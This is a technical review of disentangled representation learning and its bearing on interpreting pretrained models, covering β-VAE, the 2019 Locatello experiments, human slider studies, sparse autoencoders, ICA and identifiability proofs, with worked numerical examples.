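# Disentangled Representations and the Interpretation of Pretrained Models

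## Factors, features and directions

In machine learning, a representation is the list of numbers that a network computes from an input, such as an image or a sentence, and passes on to later steps. A disentangled representation gives each underlying factor of the data, such as an object's colour or a sentence's tense, its own part of that list. Bengio, Courville and Vincent (2012), in *Representation Learning*, made this an explicit aim for the field. They pointed out that light sources, object shapes and surface materials combine to produce an image, and argued that a good representation should separate them. They distinguished this from an invariant representation, which discards whatever the current task does not need. A disentangled representation keeps that information because future tasks are not known in advance.

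Developers train large language and vision models for purposes other than disentanglement, such as predicting the next word. Researchers who study these models still want to know where they represent colour, tense or sentiment among thousands of numbers. These researchers use their own terms, which overlap awkwardly with those of earlier work on disentanglement.

### Images made from known factors

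The simplest case is a set of artificial pictures. A graphics program draws one object in each, and the experimenter chooses its shape, colour and position. These choices form a vector z, and the program is a function g that turns them into pixels, x = g(z). An encoder network f receives only the pixels and returns a code, f(x). *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) uses data of this kind, including dSprites, a collection of simple flat shapes.

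A factor of variation is a variable that helps generate the data and takes some value in every example. For example, every object in the pictures has a position and a colour. The experimenter partly decides which variables count as factors. In Color-dSprites, a variant from the same study, the program colours each shape at random, and colour is noise rather than a factor to recover.

A disentangled representation is a code in which each part responds to only one factor of variation. If a square moves left, for example, only the part for position should change. Researchers have never settled on one formal definition. *Rethinking Disentanglement under Dependent Factors of Variation* (2024) splits the idea of one part per factor into two requirements: each unit should capture at most one factor, and each factor should occupy only one unit. A code with three units that each capture only colour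 meets the first requirement but not the second.

A "part" can contain more than one number. In *Towards a Definition of Disentangled Representations*, Higgins, Amos and colleagues (2018) describe a grid world with one object that moves horizontally or vertically and changes colour around a circle of hues. They call a representation disentangled if it splits into independent subspaces, each of which changes under one kind of transformation and is unaffected by the others. The colour subspace might hold one hue value or three values for red, green and blue. Their definition also rules out some separations. An object turned 90 degrees about one axis and then 90 degrees about another ends up facing a different way than if the turns are made in the opposite order. Rotations about the three axes therefore need one shared subspace rather than three independent ones.

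### Activations, directions and features

A pretrained model is a large network already trained on broad data, whose weights stay fixed while researchers study it. For any input, each layer computes a vector of numbers, called its activation. The network up to a given layer acts as the encoder f, although nobody chose it for having cleanly separated parts.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains why neurons, the individual entries of an activation, are often unsuitable as its parts, even though they are the obvious candidates. In a transformer, the design behind most language models, the layers read from and write to a shared vector, and no operation on that vector gives its individual axes a special status. A property can therefore just as well lie along a line that isn't aligned with any one axis. This is why researchers study directions, which are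 vectors in activation space along which some property of the input changes. The neuron axes do have a special status in some other places in the network, but single neurons there still often respond to several unrelated concepts.

With labelled examples, researchers can look for a property using a linear probe, a linear classifier or regression trained on activations to predict the label. Without labels, they can use a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that learns to rebuild activations from a few active features out of a large set. Each feature is one part of the SAE's description of an activation, usually a direction with a strength, and the full set of directions is called the dictionary. Barez and colleagues reserve the word "feature" for structures that match a concept and affect the model's behaviour, while *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi,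 Mueller and colleagues, 2026) applies it to any subspace, whose meaning must still be established. Under this looser definition, a feature may match a factor of variation, only part of one, or no named concept.

In superposition, a network stores more features than its activation space has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. Suppose a single number h equals a − b, where a and b are features that are never negative. If the two are rarely active together, a decoder can recover a from the positive part of h and b from the negative part. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that, for two features in one dimension, the error of such a decoder vanishes as the features become rarer, while any linear decoder misses at least half the variance of each. It is still a hypothesis that large language models work this way. Neurons that respond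 to several concepts are weak evidence for it, because they also occur when features have orthogonal directions that don't line up with the neuron axes.

### Four claims about a factor

"The model represents colour" can mean at least four things, and they differ in how much evidence they need.

The weakest claim is that the factor is present in the activation, meaning that some function, however complicated, could compute the factor from it. Even the raw pixels of a picture contain the object's shape in this sense.

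Linear readability is a stricter condition, requiring that a weighted sum of the activation's entries, plus a constant, give the factor's value or at least sort its categories correctly. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) recounts an experiment by Nanda and colleagues that shows how much this can depend on how the factor is described. In a small network that had learned to continue games of Othello, linear probes trained to distinguish black stones from white ones scored 62 to 75%, while probes trained to distinguish the current player's stones from the opponent's reached 99%. A stone's colour follows from whose turn it is and whether the stone belongs to the current player, so the activation may well have contained colour in a form that a weighted sum could not extract. Superposition can cause a similar gap between what an activation contains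 and what a linear probe can read. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) distinguishes building an activation by adding up feature directions from being able to read each feature back with a linear probe, since the first does not guarantee the second.

A factor is separated when a single unit, either a coordinate of the code or a direction in a method's dictionary, changes with that factor and is unaffected by the others. Disentanglement researchers want this for every factor at once. A single direction may not be enough to represent a factor, as with the colour subspace in the grid world. Lee and colleagues list studies in which language models place the days of the week around a circle, which needs two dimensions.

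The strongest claim is independent control, which means that changing a factor inside the activation changes the model's output to match and leaves the other factors as they were. Reading the factor from the activation cannot establish this. Joshi and colleagues give the example of refusal, when a model declines to answer a harmful request. A probe may predict refusal accurately from an activation because the activation and the refusal both depend on another concept encoded in an earlier layer. In that case, editing what the probe reads might not affect refusal. In their small survey of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers, roughly half could be read as asserting more than the method behind them supported. They attribute this more to unsettled terminology than to bad experiments.

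In practice, too, a feature that responds to only one concept can affect others when it is manipulated. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (Mueller, Lee and colleagues, 2025) studied sentences with known voice, tense, sentiment and subject area. Most SAE features responded to only one of these concepts, but steering the best feature for one concept often shifted several others.

### A code that mixes two factors

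The gap between linear readability and separation is easiest to see with numbers. Take pictures that vary only in position p and colour c, both on numerical scales, and an encoder whose two coordinates are

h₁ = 2p + c and h₂ = p + c.

Subtracting gives p = h₁ − h₂, and a little more algebra gives c = 2h₂ − h₁. Three pictures show what happens.

| Picture | Position p | Colour c | h₁ | h₂ | h₁ − h₂ | 2h₂ − h₁ |
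|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | 7 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| B | 3 | 2 | 8 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| C | 4 | 1 | 9 | 5 | 4 | 1 |

The last two columns reproduce the factors exactly, so a linear probe for either factor would score perfectly. But neither coordinate measures position or colour. Pictures A and B differ only in colour, and A and C differ only in position, yet both coordinates change in each case. B and C differ in both factors, and h₂ is 5 for both. It would therefore be wrong to label h₁ "the position neuron" just because it rises as the object moves.

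This plane does have a separate direction for each factor. Adding (2, 1) to the code of A gives the code of C, which changes only the position, and adding (1, 1) gives the code of B, which changes only the colour. A person can find these two directions using labels, but with only the code values would need a further assumption to prefer them to any other pair.

Even with labels, the vector that reads a factor can be mistaken for the vector that changes it. The probe for position has weights 1 and −1, which makes (1, −1) look like the position direction. Adding this vector to the code for picture A gives (8, 3), which reads as position 5 and colour −2, so the object has moved two steps but its colour has also changed by three. The two vectors line up only in special cases, such as a pure rotation of the factors. Park and colleagues, as summarised by Lee and colleagues, state measuring a concept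 with a linear probe and modifying it by adding a vector as two separate hypotheses, then show that a suitable inner product, the rule that fixes lengths and angles in the space, unites them.

### Two kinds of recovery

When the factors z are known, we can make the same distinction precise by passing them through the generator g and then the encoder f, and comparing the result, f(g(z)), with z. *Who Guards the Guardians?* (Joshi, Saulus and colleagues, 2026) sets out the standard cases, two of which matter most.

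An encoder recovers the factors up to reordering and rescaling when

f(g(z)) = PDz,

where D multiplies each factor by a nonzero number and P shuffles their order. Colour might come out first instead of third, or upside down, but each coordinate still belongs to one factor. An encoder recovers them up to an invertible linear map when

f(g(z)) = Az + b,

where A is any matrix that has an inverse and b is a constant shift. All the information survives, and every coordinate may blend every factor. The position-and-colour code is of this second sort, with rows (2, 1) and (1, 1) in A and b equal to zero.

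The paper's physical example is an electrical circuit with temperature T, resistance R, current I and voltage V. A code of (2T, −R, 0.5I, 3V) recovers the four quantities up to reordering and rescaling. If the four were instead multiplied by a full invertible matrix A, an engineer could still work out each one, but no single entry would measure temperature alone. A linear probe cannot tell the two codes apart, because its weights absorb the inverse of A.

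How much the blending matters depends on the task. In the position paper on causality, Joshi and colleagues suggest that recovery up to an invertible linear map is enough for sorting inputs into two classes. Steering, which means changing an activation along a feature's direction to change the model's behavior, requires at least a separate subspace for each concept, and editing individual pieces of knowledge requires separate elements.

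Both formulas assume that the code has exactly as many entries as there are factors. An activation in a pretrained model usually has far more entries than an experiment has labelled factors, so the definition has to be looser, requiring only that some subset of the code's entries recover the factors. The other entries can encode anything.

### A new representation or a finished one

Disentanglement researchers train a new representation and can choose a training objective that rewards separate parts, while interpretability researchers study a model that has already been trained. Mueller and colleagues treat this as the main difference between the fields. Researchers can check a representation of images from a graphics program against the recorded factors z. For a model trained on a large part of the internet, nobody has the generator g or a complete list of factors, so an experimenter can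 only label a few, such as tense or object colour, and look for where the model represents them.

The two groups also make different assumptions about how many variables there are to find. According to *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), an account of features in the language model Claude 3 Sonnet, disentanglement work generally assumes no more factors than dimensions, while dictionary methods assume more features than dimensions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) contrasts a few variables that matter in every example, such as an object's orientation, with a great many rare ones that matter only collectively.

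There are two questions about pretrained models. The empirical one is whether factors such as colour, position and tense end up in separate directions when nothing in training required it. The practical one is whether the definitions, theorems and scores developed for small synthetic images help anyone understand a large model beyond what probes and sparse autoencoders already provide.

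## What disentanglement methods do and whether they help people

Researchers often gave interpretability as a reason for training networks to separate factors. The early papers argued for some of the premises behind this reasoning and assumed others.

### Why separate factors should help

Bengio and colleagues expected the factors behind natural data to change mostly independently, with only a few changing from one moment to the next. If so, what a system learns about one factor should usually hold when the others take new values. In *β-VAE*, Higgins, Matthey and colleagues (2017) give the example of a program that chooses an object's shape, colour and size separately. If it can draw a small green apple, it can also draw a small red one or a big green one. They did not expect every factor to change independently, and allowed dependent factors to stay mixed together in a separate part of the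 code.

People must also be able to understand the factors. Bengio and colleagues did not need this premise, because they wanted separation for robustness and reuse. Different tasks depend on overlapping sets of factors, so a system that has separated the factors can reuse them across tasks. The β-VAE paper needed the premise and stated it as an assumption. The assumption is safe for dSprites, since a person wrote the program and named its settings, but it can fail elsewhere. Higgins and colleagues noted in their 2018 definition of disentanglement that the possible changes in a grid world may also divide into groups that each mix colour with position. A code that followed such a division would meet the definition but be of little use to a person. They therefore assumed a "natural" division and left finding it to later work.

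The β-VAE paper argues that if shape has its own part of the code, even a very simple linear classifier can recognise shapes, and changes in size or colour won't make it less accurate. The paper treats this as what makes the code interpretable, so it uses the classifier in place of a human reader.

It is a generous stand-in. The researchers score a code by generating pairs of images that share one factor and differ at random in the rest. They take the absolute difference between the two codes, average it over many pairs, and train a linear classifier to identify the shared factor from the result. In a separated code, the part for that factor barely differs within a pair, so the classifier can identify it. But the mixed code from the previous section, with h₁ = 2p + c and h₂ = p + c, would also score well. When the images share a position, the two coordinates differ by equal amounts. When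 they share a colour, h₁ differs by twice as much as h₂. A linear classifier can tell those ratios apart, so it would identify the right factor almost every time.

The last premise is that a network can find the factors without labels for them. Bengio and colleagues thought it would have to do so from vast quantities of unlabelled data, but left open what training objective would achieve this.

### The β-VAE objective

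β-VAE modifies the variational autoencoder (VAE), a pair of networks that compress data and rebuild it. For each image x, the encoder gives every unit of the code a mean μ and a spread σ. The system draws the unit's value at random from that bell curve, and the decoder tries to rebuild the image from the values. Training maximises

L = E[log p(x|z)] − β · KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z)).

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction. It is the average log-probability that the decoder assigns to the original image x, given a code z drawn by the encoder. In the second term, q(z|x) is the encoder's distribution for this image, and p(z) is the prior, a fixed reference distribution in which every unit has mean 0 and spread 1 and is independent of the others. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far q(z|x) is from p(z). The number β sets the weight of this penalty, and an ordinary VAE has β =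 1.

For a single unit, the KL term is ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²). A unit that outputs μ = 0 and σ = 1 for every image has a KL term of zero and carries no information. If a unit instead outputs μ = 1 and σ = 0.5 for some image, its KL term for that image is about 0.82 nats (one nat is roughly 1.44 bits). With β = 4 the penalty rises to about 3.3, so the unit has to improve the reconstruction by four times as much to lower the total loss. The KL term therefore limits how much information the code can carry about each image, and a larger β tightens the limit.

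*Understanding disentangling in β-VAE* (Burgess, Higgins and colleagues, 2018) explains why a tighter limit should separate factors. Under a tight limit, the encoder has to place the codes of different images close together, with wide spreads that overlap, so the decoder sometimes confuses one image with another. Confusing two images adds the least error when they look alike, so training pushes similar images towards neighbouring codes. The effect showed up in a dataset of blurry dots that varied only in horizontal and vertical position. An ordinary VAE spread these two factors over four units, and the rebuilt image jumped suddenly as a unit's value changed. A β-VAE with β = 150 used two units, and the dot moved smoothly.

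Smoothness alone would still allow the axes of the code to be rotated relative to the factors. Their alignment depends on the noise. The encoder sets each unit's spread separately, so it cannot give extra precision to a diagonal direction across two units. The factors separate because they affect the reconstruction by different amounts. If position matters more than size, for example, the solution with the lowest loss puts position in units with a small spread and size in a unit with a larger one.

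Burgess and colleagues tested how much each factor contributes to reconstruction by giving a simplified model the true factors of dSprites and gradually increasing how much information it could pass on. At 3.1 nats, the reconstructed images showed only the shape's position. Size became correct at 7.3 nats, shape at 15.4 and rotation at 23.8. This supports the ranking of factors, but because the model received the factors already separated, the experiment does not test whether a network would separate them itself.

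Two mathematical studies reach a similar explanation and make its weakness clearer. *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)* (2018) finds that a VAE in effect performs principal component analysis (PCA) in each small region of the data. PCA is a much older method that finds perpendicular directions in order of how much the data vary along them. *Demystifying Inductive Biases for β-VAE Based Architectures* (2021) includes a theorem that a VAE with only linear layers performs PCA outright. PCA relies only on variation, so it separates two factors if they happen to produce different amounts of it in perpendicular directions. If the amounts are equal, nothing in the method favors the true axes over diagonal ones. In the experiment by Burgess and colleagues, horizontal and vertical position always received equal shares of the information. Higgins and colleagues did find that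 the position units of their β-VAE lined up with the horizontal and vertical axes, and they reported that such alignment was common but not guaranteed.

The method's first results looked very good. On 737,280 images of hearts, ovals and squares, the β-VAE paper reports a score of 99.2% with β = 4, against 61.6% for an ordinary VAE. PCA applied to the raw pixels scored 84.9%, even though the paper warns that PCA does not generally line up with the true factors. PCA's high score is another sign that the scoring was lenient.

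As β rises, reconstructed images get blurrier, and factors that change only a few pixels can disappear from the code. This matters for interpretability because the objective weights a factor by its effect on pixels, while a small detail such as the direction of someone's gaze can matter a great deal to a person. If β is too high, the code has room for fewer dimensions than there are factors, and it starts to mix them again. The right value also varies widely. The researchers used 5 for pictures of chairs, 20 for faces rendered in 3D and 250 for photographs of celebrities. They recommend choosing β with a small set of labels or by looking at what each unit does to the images, so an otherwise unsupervised method involves human judgement. Burgess and colleagues reduced the loss of detail by raising the information limit gradually during training, so that the network could add new factors after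 separating the earlier ones.

Other methods aim at independence more directly. FactorVAE adds to the VAE a penalty on total correlation, which measures how statistically dependent the units are. InfoGAN builds on a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which a generator learns to produce images that a second network cannot distinguish from real ones. InfoGAN reserves some of the generator's random inputs and trains the system so that another network can recover their values from the image. As a result, each reserved input tends to have a visible effect. InfoGAN sometimes isolated factors that β-VAE did not cleanly separate, such as sunglasses, but it was less stable to train.

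### The 2019 experiments

By 2018 there were several such methods, each with evidence that it beat the previous ones. In work presented in 2019, Locatello and colleagues reimplemented six of them and tested them under the same conditions. They trained more than 12,000 models, running each method at six penalty strengths on seven datasets, with 50 random seeds per combination. A random seed is a number that determines a network's starting weights and other chance events in training. All the models had the same architecture and a code of ten units, and the researchers rated them with six disentanglement scores.

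The choice of method mattered less than the methods' inventors had suggested. On average, the method explained 37% of the variation in the scores. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the researchers attributed the remaining 41% to the random seed. A lucky run with a poor setting often beat an unlucky run with a good one. The researchers had fixed the six penalty strengths in advance, so a particular method might have done better with others, but no method consistently outperformed the rest across datasets.

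This much dependence on luck would be tolerable if a researcher could train 50 models and keep the best, but the best one is hard to recognise. All six scores require either many labels or access to the program that made the images, and someone who had those would not need an unsupervised method. Locatello and colleagues therefore checked whether measures that need no labels, such as the reconstruction error, the KL term and the total correlation, could be used instead, but none reliably tracked the disentanglement scores.

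They also tested whether good settings carry over from one dataset to another. They picked the setting that scored highest on one dataset by one score, trained a model with that setting and a new seed, and compared it with a randomly chosen model. The new model did at least as well 80.7% of the time on the same dataset and score. This fell to 59.3% on a different dataset, and to 54.9% when the score was different too, which is not much better than chance.

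In a less famous result, they found that most of the methods made the randomly drawn values of the units less correlated, as the objectives require. But researchers normally discard the noise and use the means as the representation, and with most methods the means became more correlated as the penalty increased. A network can therefore satisfy the objective while the units in the code that people examine become less independent.

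The same study proves that no method can recover the factors from unlabelled data alone without further assumptions about the data and the model. In its experiments, mostly on small images of single objects, six methods did not reliably produce a separated code, and there was no way to tell when they had. The experiments also gave no reliable evidence that higher scores let a classifier learn from fewer examples. The researchers did not test interpretability, but named it as one of the benefits that future work should try to demonstrate.

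Later work explained some of these failures and found ways around others. The link to PCA accounts for much of the early success. *Demystifying Inductive Biases for β-VAE Based Architectures* (2021) slightly changed standard datasets, keeping every factor but altering how much each one varied the pixels, and the leading VAE methods no longer separated the factors. In 2020, Duan and colleagues proposed a way to choose models without labels. They compared models trained from different seeds and preferred those whose codes agreed up to reordering and changes of sign, reasoning that factors can be mixed in many more ways than they can be separated. Locatello and several co-authors found that a small number of labels, or pairs of images known to differ in only a few factors, was often enough to train and select good models.

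### Experiments with people

None of this work had tested whether people find a separated code easier to understand. Ross, Chen and colleagues (2021) did so in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Generative Models by Interactive Reconstruction*, using a matching task. A participant sees two images, or two curves, made by the same decoder. One is the target. The other has a slider for each unit of its code and changes immediately as the participant moves the sliders. The participant tries to make it match the target, to 90% agreement for artificial data and 75% for handwritten digits, and may skip to the next target after 30 or 45 seconds.

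The reasoning is that people who know what each slider does can go straight to the answer instead of trying different settings. The study compared ordinary autoencoders, whose training does not encourage them to separate factors, with VAEs and, for the artificial data, with sliders that controlled the true factors. In the main experiments, each condition had 15 participants from the crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk. Ninety people worked with artificial data, 30 of them on the slider task, and 105 worked with digits. Another 13 people talked through their reasoning in smaller sessions.

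| Data | What the sliders control | Targets matched | Difficulty, 1 to 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple shapes | Ordinary autoencoder | 15% | 6.9 |
| Simple shapes | VAE | 51% | 6.2 |
| Simple shapes | True factors | 75% | 4.2 |
| Curves | Ordinary autoencoder | 34% | 5.9 |
| Curves | VAE | 63% | 4.1 |
| Curves | True factors | 83% | 4.0 |
| Digits | Ordinary autoencoder | 38% | 5.6 |
| Digits | VAE | 40% | 5.9 |
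| Digits | InfoGAN | 51% | 5.7 |
| Digits | β-TCVAE | 62% | 5.0 |
| Digits | β-TCVAE with digit labels | 73% | 3.4 |

The results with artificial data are strong evidence that separated factors help people use a code. The gap between the autoencoder and the true factors was large on both datasets and remained significant after a strict correction for the study's 435 statistical tests. Participants' comments agree with this result. One participant named all five true factors of the shapes during the first question but could not work out what the autoencoder's sliders did. On the VAE for shapes, the same person was confused by two sliders that moved the object diagonally. One would expect this kind of rotated code if horizontal and vertical position contribute equally to the reconstruction.

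The digits are closer to real use because nobody has a list of their true factors, but the evidence from them is weaker. Participants did better with β-TCVAE, a relative of FactorVAE, than with the ordinary autoencoder, though with 15 people per model the difference is only suggestive. The clearest improvement came from the version that used labels during training to give the digit's identity its own control. All the participants who talked through the task said that being able to choose the number was useful. Ross and colleagues excluded anyone who matched none of the seven digits. They kept only 42% of those who used a ten-slider autoencoder, against 88% of those who used the version with labels, so the published figures probably understate how hard the mixed codes were to use.

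A second task in the study shows that people can do well on an easier test without understanding the code. Participants saw an image and had to say whether one hidden unit was low, medium or high, with examples of each to help them. On the curves, they were right 81% of the time for the autoencoder and 65% for the true factors. They did well on the autoencoder by matching pictures by eye, because its examples happened to be easy to match. Some true factors, though simple to describe, were hard to judge from still pictures. For example, a shape rotated by nearly a full turn looks the same as one that has not been rotated.

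Standard scores did not fully predict people's experience either. The VAEs for shapes and for curves had the same DCI disentanglement score, 0.40, yet participants rated the shapes VAE much harder to use, possibly because it mixed the two directions of movement while the curves VAE kept slope and height separate.

The slider task needs a short code and a decoder that can turn any code into something a person can look at. Ross and colleagues tested codes with five and ten units, and suspected that a hundred might exceed human working memory unless only a few mattered at a time. The activations of a pretrained model have hundreds or thousands of entries, and usually no such decoder exists for them.

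*Choosing the right basis for interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2024; first titled *Local vs distributed representations*) compared how well people understood single neurons and directions in two pretrained image classifiers, ResNet50 and VGG16. The directions came from non-negative matrix factorisation, which approximates each activation as a sum of a few patterns with no negative amounts. Each participant saw nine images that strongly activated a neuron or direction and nine that weakly activated it, then chose which of two new images belonged with the strong ones. The researchers recruited 481 people for three experiments and analysed the answers of the 392 who passed their checks.

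In the first experiment, on ResNet50, people chose correctly 78.8% of the time for neurons and 83.5% for dictionary directions, where guessing would give 50%. The researchers then noticed that participants could often answer without understanding what the neuron responded to, for example when all the strong images showed monkeys and the weak ones showed furniture. In a second experiment they chose weak images from the same or related categories, and the gap widened to 76.2% for neurons and 85.1% for dictionary directions. A third experiment applied the same control to VGG16 and found 77.1% for neurons and 81.5% for dictionary directions. The advantage of dictionary directions grew in deeper layers. ResNet50 looked clearly easier to understand than VGG16 when people saw dictionary directions, but no different when they saw neurons.

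These differences are modest, and the setting favoured the dictionary. For each neuron, the researchers collected the 300 images that activated it most, learned ten directions from those images alone, and kept the direction that was most often the strongest. This pairs neurons and directions fairly, but nobody would search a whole layer this way. The researchers also thought that their control had removed only part of the shortcut. Finally, the test measures whether images have something recognisable in common, not whether a direction separates properties such as colour and object type. A direction that responded to red cars would do well even though it combines the two.

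Individual neurons still match human concepts more often than random directions do. *Network Dissection* (2017) applied random rotations to the 256 units in one layer of AlexNet, an early image classifier. The rotated layer contains the same information, but the larger the rotation, the fewer units matched human concepts. Training had therefore partly aligned the original axes with these concepts, even though no term in the objective rewarded this.

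### Separating factors in a finished model

The image experiments suggest looking for better axes in an existing model instead of training a new one. *Making Sense of CNNs* (2020) gives a practical reason for this. Methods that build interpretability into a network's design lose some performance, while a method applied to a finished network leaves it unchanged.

In *A Disentangling Invertible Interpretation Network for Explaining Latent Representations* (2020), Esser, Rombach and Ommer pass an activation from a frozen model through an invertible network, which can also run backwards to recover the activation exactly. The output has as many numbers as the input, grouped into one block for each concept and one for everything else. To teach the network a concept, they train it on pairs of images that share the concept, so that both images produce similar values in that concept's block. A person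 can then change one block, run the network backwards and give the altered activation to the original model. The researchers judged the results largely by whether such edits changed the intended property of an image. *Making Sense of CNNs* uses invertible networks for a related purpose, to show which properties of an image a classifier has kept and which it has discarded.

An invertible network loses no information when it translates an activation, but this does not ensure that the concepts were separate in the original model. The network can be highly nonlinear, so its own layers may separate concepts that the model had left mixed. A clean block for colour is good evidence that the activation contains colour, but weaker evidence that the model itself keeps colour separate from other properties.

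Linear methods are less able to do this. Independent component analysis (ICA) looks for axes along which the data are as statistically independent as possible. PCA only removes correlations, whereas ICA also uses the shape of the distribution. It needs the components to be non-Gaussian, for instance usually close to zero but occasionally large. Bengio and colleagues doubted that a linear method could recover the factors behind complex raw data, and in the β-VAE paper ICA on raw pixels scored 42%, lower than the pixels themselves. ICA is more likely to work on activations, because the pretrained model has already transformed the data nonlinearly.

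Yamagiwa, Oyama and Shimodaira (2023) applied ICA to word embeddings, the vectors that represent words, in several languages. ICA took a table of embeddings and produced no more axes than the embeddings had dimensions. The words at the far end of many axes shared a recognisable theme. Many of the axes for one language also had counterparts in others, which suggests that they reflect something in the data rather than an accident of one training run.

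Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, compared ICA with sparse autoencoders, PCA, single neurons and random directions on Pythia-70M, a small language model. For each of 150 features per method, GPT-4 read passages that activated the feature and wrote a description of it. A language model then used the description to predict the feature's activity on other text, and the score was the correlation between the predicted and actual values. Sparse autoencoders scored highest in the early layers. By layer 4 ICA scored about as well, and in the last layer sparse autoencoders had almost no advantage.

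ICA was at a disadvantage in this comparison because it converged slowly and the researchers ran it on less data. It also cannot find more components than the activation has dimensions, which would be a serious limit if the model uses superposition. The scores were also low in absolute terms. The first five features of one sparse autoencoder scored between −0.11 and 0.57. The judge was a language model that saw only text and activation values, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether the features would help a person.

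Image generators are easier to judge because anyone can look at the images. GANSpace, a method from Härkönen and colleagues (2020), feeds many random inputs to a trained GAN. It records the vectors at an early stage of the generator and runs PCA on them to get a ranked list of directions. Moving along a direction, sometimes in only some layers, can change the viewpoint, the lighting or the apparent age of a face. In diffusion models, which produce an image by removing noise step by step, Kwon and colleagues (2022) found a similarly useful space in the innermost layer of the network that removes the noise. Haas and colleagues (2023) ran PCA there and also found directions with a clear visual effect.

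The evidence for these directions is mostly edited images that the researchers inspected and named. These images show that a frozen generator has some directions people recognise, but they give little idea of how many others are unrecognisable, or how often a direction labelled "age" also changes hair or glasses. PCA also has the same weakness here as in VAEs, because it ranks directions by variance and forces them to be perpendicular. Ross and colleagues' slider task would work here with little change, since it requires only a generator and a few controls, regardless of how they were found.

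Sparse autoencoders have since become a common choice for models that are already trained. Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) show in *Projecting Assumptions* that each popular design is built on an assumption about how concepts are arranged in the activations, and tends to miss concepts arranged differently. They compare this with the 2019 result that a disentanglement method recovers the right factors only if its built-in assumptions match the structure of the data.

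## When the true factors can be recovered from data

The proof that accompanied the 2019 experiments shows that factors cannot be recovered from unlabelled data without further assumptions. It does not show which assumptions are enough, or whether large pretrained models satisfy them. Researchers call factors identifiable if the data and the stated assumptions determine them, up to specified changes such as reordering and rescaling.

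### Why unlabelled data are not enough

Suppose a graphics program draws an object's position z₁ and colour z₂ as independent standard Gaussian variables, each with mean 0 and variance 1. Now rotate the pair by 45 degrees:

u₁ = (z₁ − z₂)/√2 and u₂ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2.

The joint density of z₁ and z₂ is proportional to exp(−(z₁² + z₂²)/2), so it depends only on the distance from the origin. A rotation preserves that distance (u₁² + u₂² = z₁² + z₂²), so u₁ and u₂ are also independent standard Gaussians.

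A second program could draw u₁ and u₂, rotate them back and then run the first program. It would produce the same pictures as the first, each just as often. But moving the object without changing its colour would change both u₁ and u₂. We therefore can't tell which program made the pictures, however many we collect. A standard VAE has the same problem because its prior is also a Gaussian that is unchanged by any rotation.

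If the generator only mixes the factors linearly, Gaussians are the only distributions that cause this trouble. For smooth densities, two variables are independent when the logarithm of their joint density splits into one function of the first plus one function of the second. The mixed second derivative of that logarithm is then zero. Write ℓ₁ and ℓ₂ for the log-densities of the two factors. For the rotated pair, the mixed derivative is

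½(ℓ₁″(z₁) − ℓ₂″(z₂)).

This is zero everywhere only if both second derivatives equal the same constant, and only a Gaussian has a log-density with a constant second derivative. With any other distribution, the rotated variables depend on each other, and ICA can detect that dependence. The 2023 review *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* gives the general proof that linear ICA recovers the factors up to order and scale, even if one of them is Gaussian.

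Non-Gaussian factors no longer help once the generator can be any smooth invertible function. Hyvärinen and Pajunen (1999) proved in *Nonlinear independent component analysis* that there are then always infinitely many solutions. Their construction extends one that Darmois published in the early 1950s. For example, if the data are people's heights and weights, we can replace each person's weight with its percentile among people of the same height. These percentiles are spread evenly from 0 to 100 at every height, so they are independent of height. Height and percentile together still determine weight. Starting from weight, or from height plus twice the weight, would give a different pair of independent variables. *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* (2021) points out that the construction produces independent variables even if the original factors were dependent.

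Locatello and colleagues proved a version aimed at disentanglement. It covers two or more independent factors with any densities. There are infinitely many invertible functions that preserve the factors' joint distribution while making every new variable depend on every old factor. The proof turns the general case into the Gaussian one:

1. Replace each factor with its percentile, so that its values spread evenly between 0 and 1.
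2. Replace each percentile with the value at that percentile of a standard Gaussian.
3. Rotate the result, using a matrix with no zero entries.
4. Undo step 2, then step 1.

For two factors already spread evenly between 0 and 1, the 45-degree rotation leaves the point (0.5, 0.5) where it is. Raising only the first factor to 0.84 gives the Gaussian values (1, 0), which the rotation turns into (0.71, 0.71). Converting these back to the 0-to-1 scale gives (0.76, 0.76), so changing one factor has changed both new variables.

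The theorem applies when any generator is possible. Real generators may have a structure that excludes these scrambled alternatives.

### How sparsity breaks the tie

One assumption that can distinguish the true factors from a rotated version is that they are sparse, meaning usually zero. Suppose two independent factors are each zero in 90% of examples and take continuous values in the rest. The table compares the number of nonzero entries before and after a 45-degree rotation.

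| Active factors | Share of examples | Nonzero entries before rotation | Nonzero entries after rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81% | 0 | 0 |
| One | 18% | 1 | 2 |
| Both | 1% | 2 | 2 |
| Average | | 0.20 | 0.38 |

A single active factor contributes to both rotated coordinates, which nearly doubles the average number of active entries. (When both factors are active, a rotated coordinate is zero only if their values are exactly equal or opposite, which has probability zero.) A method that minimizes the number of active entries would therefore select the original axes.

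The advantage shrinks as the factors become more common. If each is active with probability p, the averages are 2p before the rotation and 4p − 2p² after it, a ratio of 2 − p. For factors that are always active, such as position and colour, the ratio is 1 and sparsity cannot distinguish the two codes. The argument also covers only linear mixtures. A nonlinear code could scramble the two factors only in the 1% of examples where both are active, and its average would still be 0.20.

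### Environments, pairs and simpler generators

Data from several known environments can make the true factors recoverable even in the Gaussian case. Suppose the object moves around more in a second batch of pictures, so that position has variance 4 while colour still has variance 1. The covariance of the rotated variables u₁ and u₂ is half the difference between these variances. It was 0 in the first batch and is 1.5 in the second, so u₁ and u₂ are no longer independent, whereas position and colour are independent in both batches.

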